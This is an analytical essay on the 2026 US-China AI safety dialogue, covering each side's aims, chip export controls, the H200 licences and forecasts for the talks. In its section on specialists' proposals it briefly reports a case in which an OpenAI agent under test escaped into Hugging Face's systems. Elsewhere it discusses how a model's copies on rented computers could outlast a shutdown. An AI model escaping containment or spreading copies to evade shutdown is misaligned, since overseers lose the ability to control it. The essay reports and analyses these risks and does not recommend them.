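A think tank is neither a criminal gang nor a terrorist group, so Bessent's stated aim doesn't explain this refusal. An existing Anthropic policy does. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reported that in September 2025 the company barred majority Chinese-owned companies from its services, saying it wanted to prevent an American adversary from advancing in AI. Security was another plausible reason, since anyone who can use Mythos to find and repair flaws can also use it to find and attack them, and Anthropic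 had no obvious way to check which a Chinese institution was doing. But that is a concern about the Chinese state, and Bessent's stated aim covered only non-state actors.

### Does the framing protect the American lead?

Some Chinese commentators thought this was its real function. On 30 August Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV and often used to signal official thinking, called American proposals for "control" an attempt to make China accept an order partly defined by American companies. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) also reports that Chinese officials feared Mythos could be used as an offensive weapon against their country, and asked why Anthropic would not let China use it for normal purposes.

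Bessent's aim does not address that fear. An agreement that covered only non-state actors would leave both governments free to use AI in their own hacking, and the American government would have the better models. Trump was frank about the hacking when a reporter asked him on the flight home about Chinese code hidden in American infrastructure. He said it was very possible and added, "we're doing things to them". Leaving out state operations made the talks easier to start, since neither side had to give anything up, but those operations were what worried the Chinese officials most.

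Singer answers this kind of suspicion by arguing that a model built in San Francisco or Shenzhen can do catastrophic harm anywhere, and that neither government can contain the misuse alone. Singer seems right about the danger. Chinese and American banks presumably share a lot of software, such as the Linux operating system, in which Z.ai's models also found flaws. When Linux's maintainers publish a fix, a bank in Shanghai can install it as easily as one in New York.

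The remedies are less evenly shared. Anthropic's partners could use Mythos to check their own systems before attackers had anything like it, but Chinese banks could not. Washington could have offered to pass on warnings about flaws in systems that Chinese banks use without giving up much of its lead, but Bessent did not offer this in his May interviews.

Officials also seem to have been alarmed about misuse, and they were willing to restrict American companies because of it. Washington asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 from most of its American customers and risked the shutdown of Anthropic's best models for more than two weeks. American companies lost business from both steps while their Chinese competitors carried on, so a government that cared only about staying ahead would probably not have taken them. By the end of the summer, however, officials had not told Beijing which Chinese models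 they wanted restricted or what they would do in return.

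## What Beijing wanted: development, equal standing and a say in the rules

Chinese officials were vaguer about their aims than Bessent was about his. In early September, more than three months after the summit, Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, wrote that Beijing had "yet to articulate publicly a clear agenda" for the renewed talks. She thought this left Washington to propose many of the topics. Beijing's aims have to be inferred from an ambassador's interview, a newspaper commentary, a few answers at press briefings and a long speech by Xi. These sources are fairly consistent, and hackers and terrorists are not the main concern in any of them.

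### The official line

Xie Feng's remark about checking the brakes comes from an interview that *Newsweek* published the day before Trump arrived in Beijing. According to CGTN (2026), he also said that competition in AI was "only natural" and called for equal emphasis on development and security. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, so the term could cover a malfunctioning model as well as a hostile government. But Xie clearly expected AI development to go ahead, and much of what he said about AI argued against exclusion. He said the world did not want an "iron curtain" in AI or attempts to fence the technology off.

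A week later Guo Jiakun paired the "development" of AI with its "governance". Chinese leaders use "governance" to cover more than safety. When Xi (2026) spoke about improving global governance in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance*, he meant the role of the United Nations, common technical standards and help for poorer countries. He dealt with risk under a separate heading. So Guo's "governance" probably refers only partly to danger.

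The fullest statement on cooperation with Washington came on 1 June in a commentary in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper. Tian (2026), in *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*, called it one of Beijing's clearest accounts of how AI fits into the relationship. The commentary repeats several of Xie's phrases almost word for word, including the iron curtain and his hope that AI would become a "new frontier" for cooperation, which suggests that the ambassador was following an agreed line. The "AI Iron Curtain" is presumably a world split into an American and a Chinese camp, each with its own chips, models and customers.

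The commentary's case for cooperation is largely commercial. Its examples include Nvidia, Microsoft and AMD doing business with Chinese AI developers, a joint project between Nvidia and the computer maker Lenovo, and a Fox News presenter who bought a grilled sausage from a robot in a Beijing convenience store. Risks appear only in general terms. The obstacles it lists are all American limits on investment, chip exports and cloud computing. The newspaper wrote that China would firmly defend its right to development against them.

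### What "development cooperation" means

For Chinese officials, cooperation on development includes not just joint research but also access to technology, open exchange between scientists and companies, aid to poorer countries, and a leading role for the UN.

Xi touched on all of these in his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. He asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, and said that no country should put its own security above everyone else's. He named nobody, but this closely resembles the *People's Daily*'s complaint about American restrictions. He also urged countries to encourage open source and sharing.

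That support for open source was not guaranteed. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialists' reactions, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes that Chinese companies might stop publishing their models because frontier models cost so much to train that the companies need more revenue, and because the risks of release grow as the models become more powerful. But she also writes that the popularity of Chinese open models gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

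The two governments' aims conflict here. If DeepSeek withheld its best model to keep it from criminals, as Bessent's aim required, a health ministry in Africa that couldn't afford an American model would lose access to DeepSeek's as well.

Xi's offers of aid were specific but small. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars over five years, which is fewer than ten places per country each year if they are spread across more than a hundred countries. He also promised AI centres with six groups of countries, including the African Union and the Arab League, and said China would enable 30 countries to use MAZU, its AI-powered weather-warning system.

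The day before the speech, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. DW reported that they included Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, along with 12 Asian and 10 African countries. Schaefer describes the organisation as a Chinese bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance. She notes that China's earlier attempts to found such bodies have not been very successful, though she finds this offer more attractive than most.

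Guo said on 28 September that China wanted the UN to remain the main channel for governing AI worldwide, according to Xinhua's Russian service. A reporter had asked whether the dialogue with Washington would be a sufficient framework. The UN suits Beijing because poorer countries, which China is courting, have most of the votes in the General Assembly.

China could carry out most of this programme, such as training foreign officials and founding organisations, without American consent. It did need access and exchange from Washington, which meant fewer restrictions, the best known being those on chips. Fudan University's researchers made a similar division in May, when they assigned crisis communication, misuse of models and emergencies to the two-country talks and left inclusive governance to wider bodies.

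### One phrase, two meanings

Beijing could also gain from the talks even if it won no concessions on technology. At the September briefing, Guo called the talks an integral part of building constructive strategic stability, the formula that Xi and Trump had adopted in May. The *People's Daily* had also linked the talks to that formula in June.

*Strategic stability* comes from nuclear arms control, where it means that neither side would gain by striking first. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, writes that in Washington the phrase often implies reducing risk between rival powers, while Beijing uses it to mean much more. She thinks Washington wanted "managed trade" from the summit and Beijing wanted "managed competition".

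Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, explained what China meant on the last evening of the summit. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), he says that competition must be "healthy", with each country learning from the other, obeying rules and trying to outdo itself. He adds that the two must respect each other's political systems, "core interests and major concerns" and "right to development". He does not mention AI, but the *People's Daily* cited the same right two weeks later in objecting to American technology restrictions.

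Suppose the Commerce Department puts a Chinese AI laboratory on the Entity List a week before a round of talks. An American official could sincerely say that strategic stability was intact, because the risk of war had not changed and the talks were going ahead, while a Chinese official could just as sincerely say that Washington had broken its word by pushing competition beyond "proper limits" and interfering with China's development. Xiao seems to have had such a case in mind when she asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting.

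The formula also helps China's standing. Clarke (2026) argues that it presents China as a peer of the United States in maintaining international order. Bessent had said that the talks were possible because America was ahead, but a regular meeting between what Guo called "two leading AI powers" implies something closer to equality. Beijing gets this benefit even if the talks produce nothing.

How much Trump gave away by accepting the phrase is debatable. The German Marshall Fund's *Beijing Wrote the Script* calls the adoption of Beijing's wording a significant diplomatic win for China and says China will use it to "try to police US behavior" in areas it considers its core interests. But it also acknowledges that the phrase means little to the American public, so a president who ignored the Chinese reading would probably suffer little political damage at home. The White House had also attached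 a condition of "fairness and reciprocity". In the Russian version of Guo's September remarks, the conditions are respect, fairness and equality. The change from reciprocity to equality would be significant if it were deliberate, but it may only be a translator's choice.

Tying the AI talks to the whole relationship also exposes them to disputes that have nothing to do with AI. Wang said that the entire relationship would be in great jeopardy if the two countries mishandled Taiwan, so a quarrel over Taiwan could end the talks even if both sides' AI specialists wanted to continue.

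### What the specialists proposed

Chinese scholars were more specific than Chinese officials. The scholars' proposals are not government policy, as AI Safety in China cautions, but they help shape the debate inside the country.

Xiao wants the governments to start with a few dangers that plainly threaten both, and she called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic". In May, Xiao's *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026) singled out cyberattacks and the misuse of biology, where small groups or even individuals might gain abilities that only advanced state laboratories once had. This focus is close to Bessent's stated aim. By September, Xiao was calling misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation.

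She also worries that one government might mistake a technical failure for an attack, a risk Bessent didn't raise in May. If a faulty AI agent disrupted a power grid, officials might have very little time to work out whether another state had sent it. Xiao therefore proposed that the relevant agencies name emergency contact points. The two governments agreed on a direct line for AI incidents that same month. As a sign that help with such incidents can cross borders, she cites a reported case in which an OpenAI agent under test escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an open Chinese model from Z.ai helped to contain it.

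Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua University, wants to build on the 2024 statement about human control of nuclear weapons. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), he suggests persuading Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle, taking it to the UN, and perhaps extending it to other strategic weapons. He also wants specialists to break nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into separate steps, identify what AI could do wrong at each, and agree on red lines. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications is unrealistic.

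This would fix the main weakness of the 2024 statement, which left human control undefined. It would also be harder to achieve than anything Xiao proposes. Russia has opposed similar language before, and Sun himself doubts that either country will soon be open about its nuclear forces. He advises against rushing into substantive military talks.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University is more concerned with who does the checking. In *Shared safety responsibility*, Cai (2026) supports exchanges on how to test models, classify risks and report incidents if they are reciprocal. She writes that China would not accept review or compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US", and that neither country should use safety testing as an excuse to inspect the other's model weights, training data or engineering details.

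Her conditions would allow two laboratories, for example, to run the same test on their own models and compare the results without handing over any weights. But they would rule out the strongest kind of checking, in which one country's inspectors examine the other's unreleased models. Washington does not need Chinese consent to test models that Chinese companies have already published. Under Cai's principle, Beijing could discuss the method behind the British and American tests of Kimi K3 while refusing to treat the scores as an international standard.

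The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), the think tank that had raised AI the day before the presidents' talks, is linked to the state, so its views may be closer to official thinking. In *The Great Changes in the World* (2026), CICIR researchers write that China and the United States have entered a "strategic stalemate" and need a framework of constructive strategic stability. They propose extending this framework to AI, with the two countries jointly leading others towards rules, arguing that no other country has the capacity and convening power. They cite Mythos as an example of how quickly the risks are growing. According to AI Safety in China's summary, they also warn that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises.

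CICIR's proposal is hard to reconcile with the others. Sun insists that cooperation should not create a "G2", a world run by two powers, and Cai says that AI governance cannot become a closed club. Beijing's official position contains the same tension, because China wants Washington to recognise it as one of the two countries that matter most in AI but also wants poorer countries to see it as their champion against rule by a few.

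### Does Beijing worry about the danger?

Many people outside China think Beijing cares about developing AI and not about its dangers. *The New York Times* reported some evidence for this on 27 September. According to ZN.UA's summary, many people in China regard warnings of catastrophe as remote and Western. It seems almost unthinkable to them that the Communist Party could lose control of a technology, since it brought the internet under control and locked down cities during the pandemic. Afra Wang, a journalist in Silicon Valley, noted that the authorities can cut off a whole city's electricity, and asked how anyone could persuade such a party to fear something inside a computer. More cynical observers see the warnings as a trick to stop Chinese companies from overtaking American ones. Chinese media have accused American companies of using fear as marketing.

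This is good evidence of a mood, but weaker evidence of what the leadership thinks. People can also believe the party could switch off a rogue system and still take the danger seriously. That belief is probably overconfident, because cutting the power works if the system is in one city but doesn't help much if copies are running on rented computers in several countries, and anyone can copy an open-weight model.

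Xi said in July that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and he called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing for DigiChina, calls this his first known reference to loss of control in connection with AI specifically. Xiao reports that the chair's statement from the same conference urged cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorist organisations, extremist groups and transnational criminal networks. China had therefore endorsed much of Bessent's aim on paper two months before the talks began.

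The party's own newspaper has published a stronger warning. In a People's Daily (2026) discussion of superintelligence, the scientist Zeng Yi said that an arms race could do immeasurable harm and that it would be better to slow down slightly and make safety solid.

The newspaper would probably not have printed the scientist's warning if the leadership regarded such risks as a Western fantasy, but the warning is not a policy. In May *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, published an article by Yu Xiaohui, the head of a Chinese research academy for information technology, who recalled Xi's instruction that accelerating AI development was a strategic question for the country. Warnings about AI risks and calls for faster development are both acceptable in the party's leading publications, and neither article commits anyone to a trade-off between the two.

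"Control" is ambiguous as well. Arcesati notes that in Chinese AI policy it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She doubts that Xi's speech, or other signals at the time, showed that China's leaders shared Western safety researchers' worry that a capable model might pursue goals its makers never intended. She adds that an essay published in the party's theory journal the day before the speech seems to lean towards a wider idea of control, in which people keep their own judgment and power in an age of AI. Western debates put more stress on existential risk from superintelligence.

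Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group has a plausible explanation for the change. She writes in the same collection that when Chinese models lagged, decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and regulated applications instead. The official language changed as the models approached the frontier. She leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic, since a country that wants to lead on global rules has to engage with other countries' concerns.

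Sullivan said China was cool in Geneva because the risks seemed abstract and American proposals for limits looked like a trap. Xi's speech suggests that the risks had since come to seem less abstract, but Cai's conditions and the talk of fear as marketing both reflect continued suspicion of American proposals. Beijing seems increasingly worried about dangerous AI, but it does not trust Washington to define the danger, and it had not publicly offered to slow Chinese development to reduce it.

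Restricting open models would be a more convincing sign, because Beijing would lose influence abroad. By July, the media were reporting that it might limit access to some of these models. But Arcesati points out that the motive could be fear of runaway AI or simply a wish to keep Chinese know-how at home.

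## Whether chip export controls belong in the talks

Many who expected little from the AI dialogue thought Beijing would cooperate only in exchange for relief from American chip controls. By the time of the summit, Washington had relaxed one of those controls, but no Chinese company had received a chip as a result, partly because the Chinese government had told its companies to wait.

### What a licence allows

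To train a frontier model, a developer repeatedly adjusts billions of parameters while the model processes an enormous amount of text. Each calculation is simple, but there are so many that developers spread them over thousands of chips for weeks or months. A training run that takes three months on 20,000 chips would take about a year on 5,000, so a company with only 5,000 would probably train a smaller model. Running a finished model takes chips too, because they have to read its parameters from memory repeatedly to produce an answer. A company that is short of chips has to turn customers away or let the model do less work for each of them.

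Washington first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Exporters need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which used to apply a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse. In December 2025 Trump announced he would allow sales of the H200. The bureau put this into effect in January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in which it promised to consider each application on its merits.

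Under the rule, an eligible chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000. This score multiplies the trillions of operations the chip does each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The chip must also move less than 6,500 gigabytes a second to and from memory. The H200 meets both limits. Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained barred from direct export to China. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* ranks the H200 second only to the B200, a Blackwell chip, and well above the H20, which Washington had cleared for China half a year earlier.

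A licence permits sales only under certain conditions. The exporter must show that the sale won't delay chips for American customers. Its total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States. The H200 is made in Taiwan, so it must pass through the United States for testing on its way to China, and the US government charges a 25 per cent tariff on it there.

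### What Chinese companies could buy and what they got

Reuters reported during the May summit that Washington had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chip, but that Nvidia had not yet delivered any, according to the version in Aaj TV's *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* names Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com among the buyers and reports that each licence covered up to 75,000 chips. American officials had discussed a cap of that size in March, with comparable AMD chips counting towards it, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026).

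Ten companies buying 75,000 chips each would have bought 750,000 in total, but the actual ceiling was somewhat higher. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that the bureau had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips by 11 May, according to licensing records the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. That was about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million chips the two companies had asked to sell. Alibaba was approved for 75,000, but Tencent and its subsidiaries were approved for 150,000, twice the reported cap. Baidu was approved for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000.

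The Pentagon lists all four companies as having ties to the Chinese military. McGuire, the former Biden official who expects Beijing to use the talks to extract concessions, said it was "astonishing" that they had received over 30 per cent of the AI chips sent to China (AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026)). His percentage fits the four companies' share of the approvals, which is 272,000 of the nearly 900,000 chips. But few of the approved chips had reached their buyers.

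In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told Congress that the quantity shipped so far was "trivial". By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). By November several other large internet companies had reportedly received similar amounts. Even if all ten companies in the May report had received 10,000 each, the total would be 100,000, little more than a tenth of what Washington had approved.

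A much larger number, about 600,000 H200s, were in storage in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Nvidia's reported sales for the previous quarter probably did not include most of them. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the three months to 25 October, which would be only $4,000 each for 600,000 chips, a small fraction of an H200's usual price. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China but did not explain why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

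### Did Beijing want the chips?

Beijing's main wish was arguably an end to chip restrictions. Chinese officials had protested against the controls for years, including in Geneva in 2024. In June 2026 the *People's Daily* listed limits on chip exports among the obstacles to cooperation on AI, and the heads of Chinese laboratories were complaining openly that they lacked computing power. When Beijing decided in July to let companies buy some H200 chips, analysts told Feng (*Game-changer?*, 2026) that it wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck".

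But Beijing showed little urgency about the controls. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) describes them as "notably absent" from the summit, partly because China was becoming more self-sufficient and felt less need for relief. Trump did say that he had discussed Nvidia's chips with Xi, according to The Star, but that does not mean they bargained over the controls. Even the July decision was cautious. Companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance had to tell officials how many chips they wanted and why, and the total for all companies might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported in August that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, which may be why so many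 chips ended up in Hong Kong.

Bessent drew a similar conclusion after the leaders met again in November. He told CNBC that he had seen "a paucity of orders" for the H200 from Chinese buyers, which he attributed to China's efforts to develop its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was probably right about the motive, but "orders" is misleading because Chinese technology companies wanted the chips and could not get enough import permits from their own government. Bessent also had a reason to play down Chinese demand, because the administration was under attack that week for approving so many sales.

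Beijing could still want export controls lifted without wanting to buy H200s, because the controls affected it in different ways. The H200 licences relaxed one control but left others in place, including those on Blackwell chips and chipmaking machines. The machines would help Chinese manufacturers improve their own chips, while H200s would compete with those chips for customers.

Dependence was another problem, because a Chinese company that built its data centres around the H200 would need Washington's permission and Nvidia's cooperation each time it wanted more chips. Nvidia's decision to stop shipping, six months after the approvals became public, must have strengthened the argument for Chinese chips.

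Chinese officials also object to the controls on grounds of status, as an attempt to hold their country back, and they could keep objecting even if China never imported another American chip. So Beijing probably did want the restrictions gone, but the specific relief Washington had offered was worth less to it than the pessimists assumed.

### Three views of a bargain

When news of possible AI talks broke in May, American specialists disagreed about what Washington should do with its chip export controls. Domino Theory collected several of their views.

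McGuire wants Washington to combine a narrow safety dialogue with tighter controls that "expand the U.S. lead in AI as much as possible". He argues that with a large lead, the United States could decide which AI regulations are best and then push China to adopt them. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories and would gain from their difficulties, made a related argument in a policy memo published around the time of the summit. The company argued that if Chinese models catch up, AI developers in both countries will feel pressure to release products sooner and spend less time making them safe, and both governments might hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

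*Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, goes further and treats even small sales of the H200 as a serious risk.

Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, thinks this approach would damage the talks it is supposed to strengthen, because a strategy that portrays Chinese progress as the product of theft and loopholes would make technical discussions harder. He wrote that Anthropic's memo does not explain why closer engagement on safety would survive the diplomatic effects of "sharper competitive denial".

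It is also unclear how McGuire's leverage would work. A control gives Washington bargaining power only if Beijing believes that Washington might relax it, and McGuire wants to keep tightening. Chinese officials would then have no obvious reason to adopt American rules, unless perhaps they thought the rules were good. The argument about time is stronger but also incomplete, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are already racing one another, and a longer lead over China would remove only some of the pressure to release models early.

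By contrast, Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, where McGuire also works, thinks Washington should consider loosening the controls in return for a pact on AI safety. He calls the controls "an act of aggression" and points out that they did not stop China from building powerful AI. "So we shouldn't view this as something we could never compromise on," he says.

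Mallaby is right that the controls have not kept China far from the frontier, although Chinese models might well have been better without them. But under his bargain, China would receive chips that it could use for years, whatever happened to the pact. In return, the United States would receive a promise about how Chinese laboratories build or release their models, which is much harder to check and easier to abandon.

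Washington didn't offer the H200 licences in return for anything on AI safety, so they are not a direct test of Mallaby's idea. But if Beijing would not let its companies import most of the H200s they could already buy, more H200s would not persuade it to restrict its laboratories. Washington would probably have to offer Blackwell chips or chip-making machines, which McGuire and most of Congress would least like to give up.

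The remaining option is to keep the two subjects apart. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend this, and it was the Biden administration's policy in Geneva. Some people who are mainly worried about trade also support it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports that some former American officials object to trading national security decisions for commercial concessions or government revenue. They say Washington used to refuse when China tried to negotiate on those terms.

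Keeping chip export controls out of the talks seems the most practical choice for a modest agenda. The two governments can warn each other about a criminal group without settling which chips Alibaba may buy. But both sides have to agree to keep the issues separate, and the Chinese delegation refused to do so in 2024.

By 2026 Washington wasn't very consistent about keeping export controls separate from its diplomacy with Beijing either. The Commerce Department had held off on adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) cites Reuters's sources as saying that the administration was trying not to raise tensions with Beijing. In July Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the department had listed no Chinese company since the previous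 October, the longest gap in more than a decade. He said Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip in broader negotiations with China". Kessler replied that it was important to enforce the existing list.

Keeping export controls out of the talks would also become harder if the talks grew more ambitious. Sullivan has said that algorithms are much harder to count than missiles. Chips are easier to track because they are physical objects that come from a handful of manufacturers and need large buildings and a lot of electricity. If the two governments agreed to limit how models are trained, inspectors would probably have to start with the chips.

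### The restrictions of 16 November

Ordinary export controls apply when a chip crosses a border, so for several years Chinese companies could lawfully avoid them by renting chips abroad. A data centre in Malaysia could buy several thousand Blackwell chips and rent them out over the internet, and a company in Hangzhou could use them to train a model and download the result without any chip entering China. Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman who introduced a bill to control such rentals, told Congress that the gap gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions.

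Commerce had dealt with part of the problem on 31 May, when it issued guidance stating that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company is located (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). That covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but not a Malaysian data centre operator with Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) also told data centre operators that the guidance didn't require them to stop using chips they already had.

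On 16 November the department issued a new rule targeting the rentals themselves. The rule is meant to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to use American chips "to train advanced SI models", according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). (SI, for "super intelligence", is the administration's preferred name for AI.) Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify who is using their machines. Exporters also need additional licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees an unusually high risk that buyers will pass them on. The rule took effect immediately, but companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get the new licences.

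The rule's stated target is the training of advanced models by foreign companies. Terrorist groups do not rent thousands of Blackwell chips to train frontier models, so the rule has little to do with the purpose Bessent gave for the AI dialogue in May. It does fit his other theme, that the United States must stay ahead. It may also have taken more from Beijing than the H200 licences had ever given it, because rented chips could be newer than any China was allowed to import.

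Rented computing power might have been a better thing to bargain with than chips, because a provider can cut off a customer that breaks an agreement. Washington restricted these rentals without publicly asking Beijing for anything in return.

A scandal at home seems to explain the timing better than any plan for the talks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed. The Singapore-based company supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, and American authorities are investigating whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China. Bessent had publicly accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Trump suggested that Lutnick, the commerce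 secretary, may have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and said, "I understand both sides of it."

If Trump was right about the delay, Washington had for some time been linking its chip controls to its general relationship with China, above all to the trade truce. There is no sign that anyone offered Beijing looser controls in return for better behaviour on AI safety. Almost every expert would consider linking the controls to the general relationship a poor approach. McGuire would say that it gave up part of the US lead, and Mallaby could reply that it produced no safety pact.

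The rule did not derail the talks that week, although Xiao Qian had asked both governments to avoid new technology restrictions just before a meeting. Trump left for Asia the day the rule appeared and met Xi in Shenzhen three days later. By Bessent's account, they agreed there that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. The meeting is only weak evidence against the view that any tightening would wreck the talks, because Chinese companies had barely begun to feel the rule's effects.

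Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". He added that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. Beijing might have valued a promise not to tighten the restrictions further, but he did not present his remarks as one. He also could not have guaranteed one alone, because senators were working on bills that would let Congress review licences for advanced AI chips and would press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chip-making equipment.

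## The argument that little would follow, premise by premise

Chips were only one reason to expect little from the dialogue. Many commentators in the spring and summer of 2026 thought the two governments were too far apart on AI, or trusted each other too little, to agree on anything important. The American officials preparing the trip had some of the lowest expectations.

### The forecasts

Over the weekend before the summit, a US official told reporters that any discussion of AI in Beijing would be preliminary. The visit was a chance to "open up a conversation" and see whether the two countries should set up a channel of communication, according to Talcott (2026), in *Trump trip to China to focus on Iran, AI, and trade*. On 13 May Laurie Chen reported for Reuters that two US officials who knew about the preparations thought substantive commitments were unlikely. Her reasons for the low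 expectations were that the Treasury and the Chinese finance ministry do not specialise in AI and that the Trump administration had only recently taken an interest in vetting advanced models for safety. Officials often talk down a summit beforehand to make a modest result look better, so their briefings are weaker evidence than an outsider's forecast.

Outsiders were not much more hopeful. Michael Jinghan Zeng of City University of Hong Kong thought the two presidents might "commit to some rhetorical signal" that later talks could build on. Chen Liang, who runs a consultancy, expected no "dramatic breakthroughs". McGuire, the former Biden official, warned that China was largely unwilling to make or keep serious international commitments on AI safety. All three views come from an AFP article published by Hürriyet Daily News, *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*.

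Several dismissals of the summit covered the whole event and said little or nothing about AI. Semafor's *Good vibes, but little substance after China summit* (2026) says that the aircraft and farm deals were smaller than expected or vague, and does not mention AI. The Atlantic Council's *What did Trump and Xi accomplish?* (2026) calls the summit "a big show—with little to show for it", a judgment that covers trade, technology and the war in Iran. One of its experts, Matthew Kroenig, welcomed the lack of a breakthrough because the only ones he could imagine were impossible or undesirable. In *Trump leaves China after much pomp and pageantry* (Magnier, Frontado and colleagues, 2026), the former trade official Wendy Cutler says that the economic results were "way below expectations". The article lists AI among the subjects on which nobody yet knew whether the leaders had agreed. These verdicts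 came out around the time Trump flew home, before Beijing confirmed the AI dialogue on 19 May.

*What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, published the following week by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds "little indication of meaningful progress on the core disputes" over AI and cybersecurity. It notes that China had announced a dialogue but gave no date, and that Washington had announced nothing similar.

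American senators disagreed about whether to talk, and not along party lines. James Lankford, a Republican, told Semafor that the two countries needed a dialogue about "parameters", so that there would be "some kind of international agreement". Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was not opposed but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, said "I don't see the path right now" and thought that talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Unlike the analysts, who feared that the talks would achieve nothing, Blumenthal feared that China would gain from them at American expense.

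Anna Sytnik, a political scientist at St Petersburg State University, gave the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* a more detailed forecast, which TASS's *Press review* translated on 18 May. She thought a deal would most likely consist of "limited technical measures", such as restricting access to powerful models and sharing assessments of cyber and biological risks. She expected the agreements to be modest, compliance to be limited, and both countries to keep their freedom in military AI.

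In July, after news that the talks would take place in September, the Chinese columnist Chen Xia predicted "a handful of toothless risk management clauses". He thought Washington would not compromise on access to technology or export controls, the issues China truly cared about. He said Trump was making a tactical gesture before the November midterm elections and would return to containing China afterwards (quoted in Asia Times, 2026).

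### What would count as substance

These forecasters used words like "substantive" and "modest" without saying where one ends and the other begins. A rough scale makes it easier to compare them:

1. The two governments hold a meeting.
2. They agree on an agenda, so that both delegations arrive prepared to discuss the same subjects.
3. They state a common principle, as Biden and Xi did in 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons.
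4. They set up a working procedure, for instance a telephone line with named officials at each end and a rule about when to call.
5. They make commitments that each can check, as in nuclear treaties that let inspectors count missiles.

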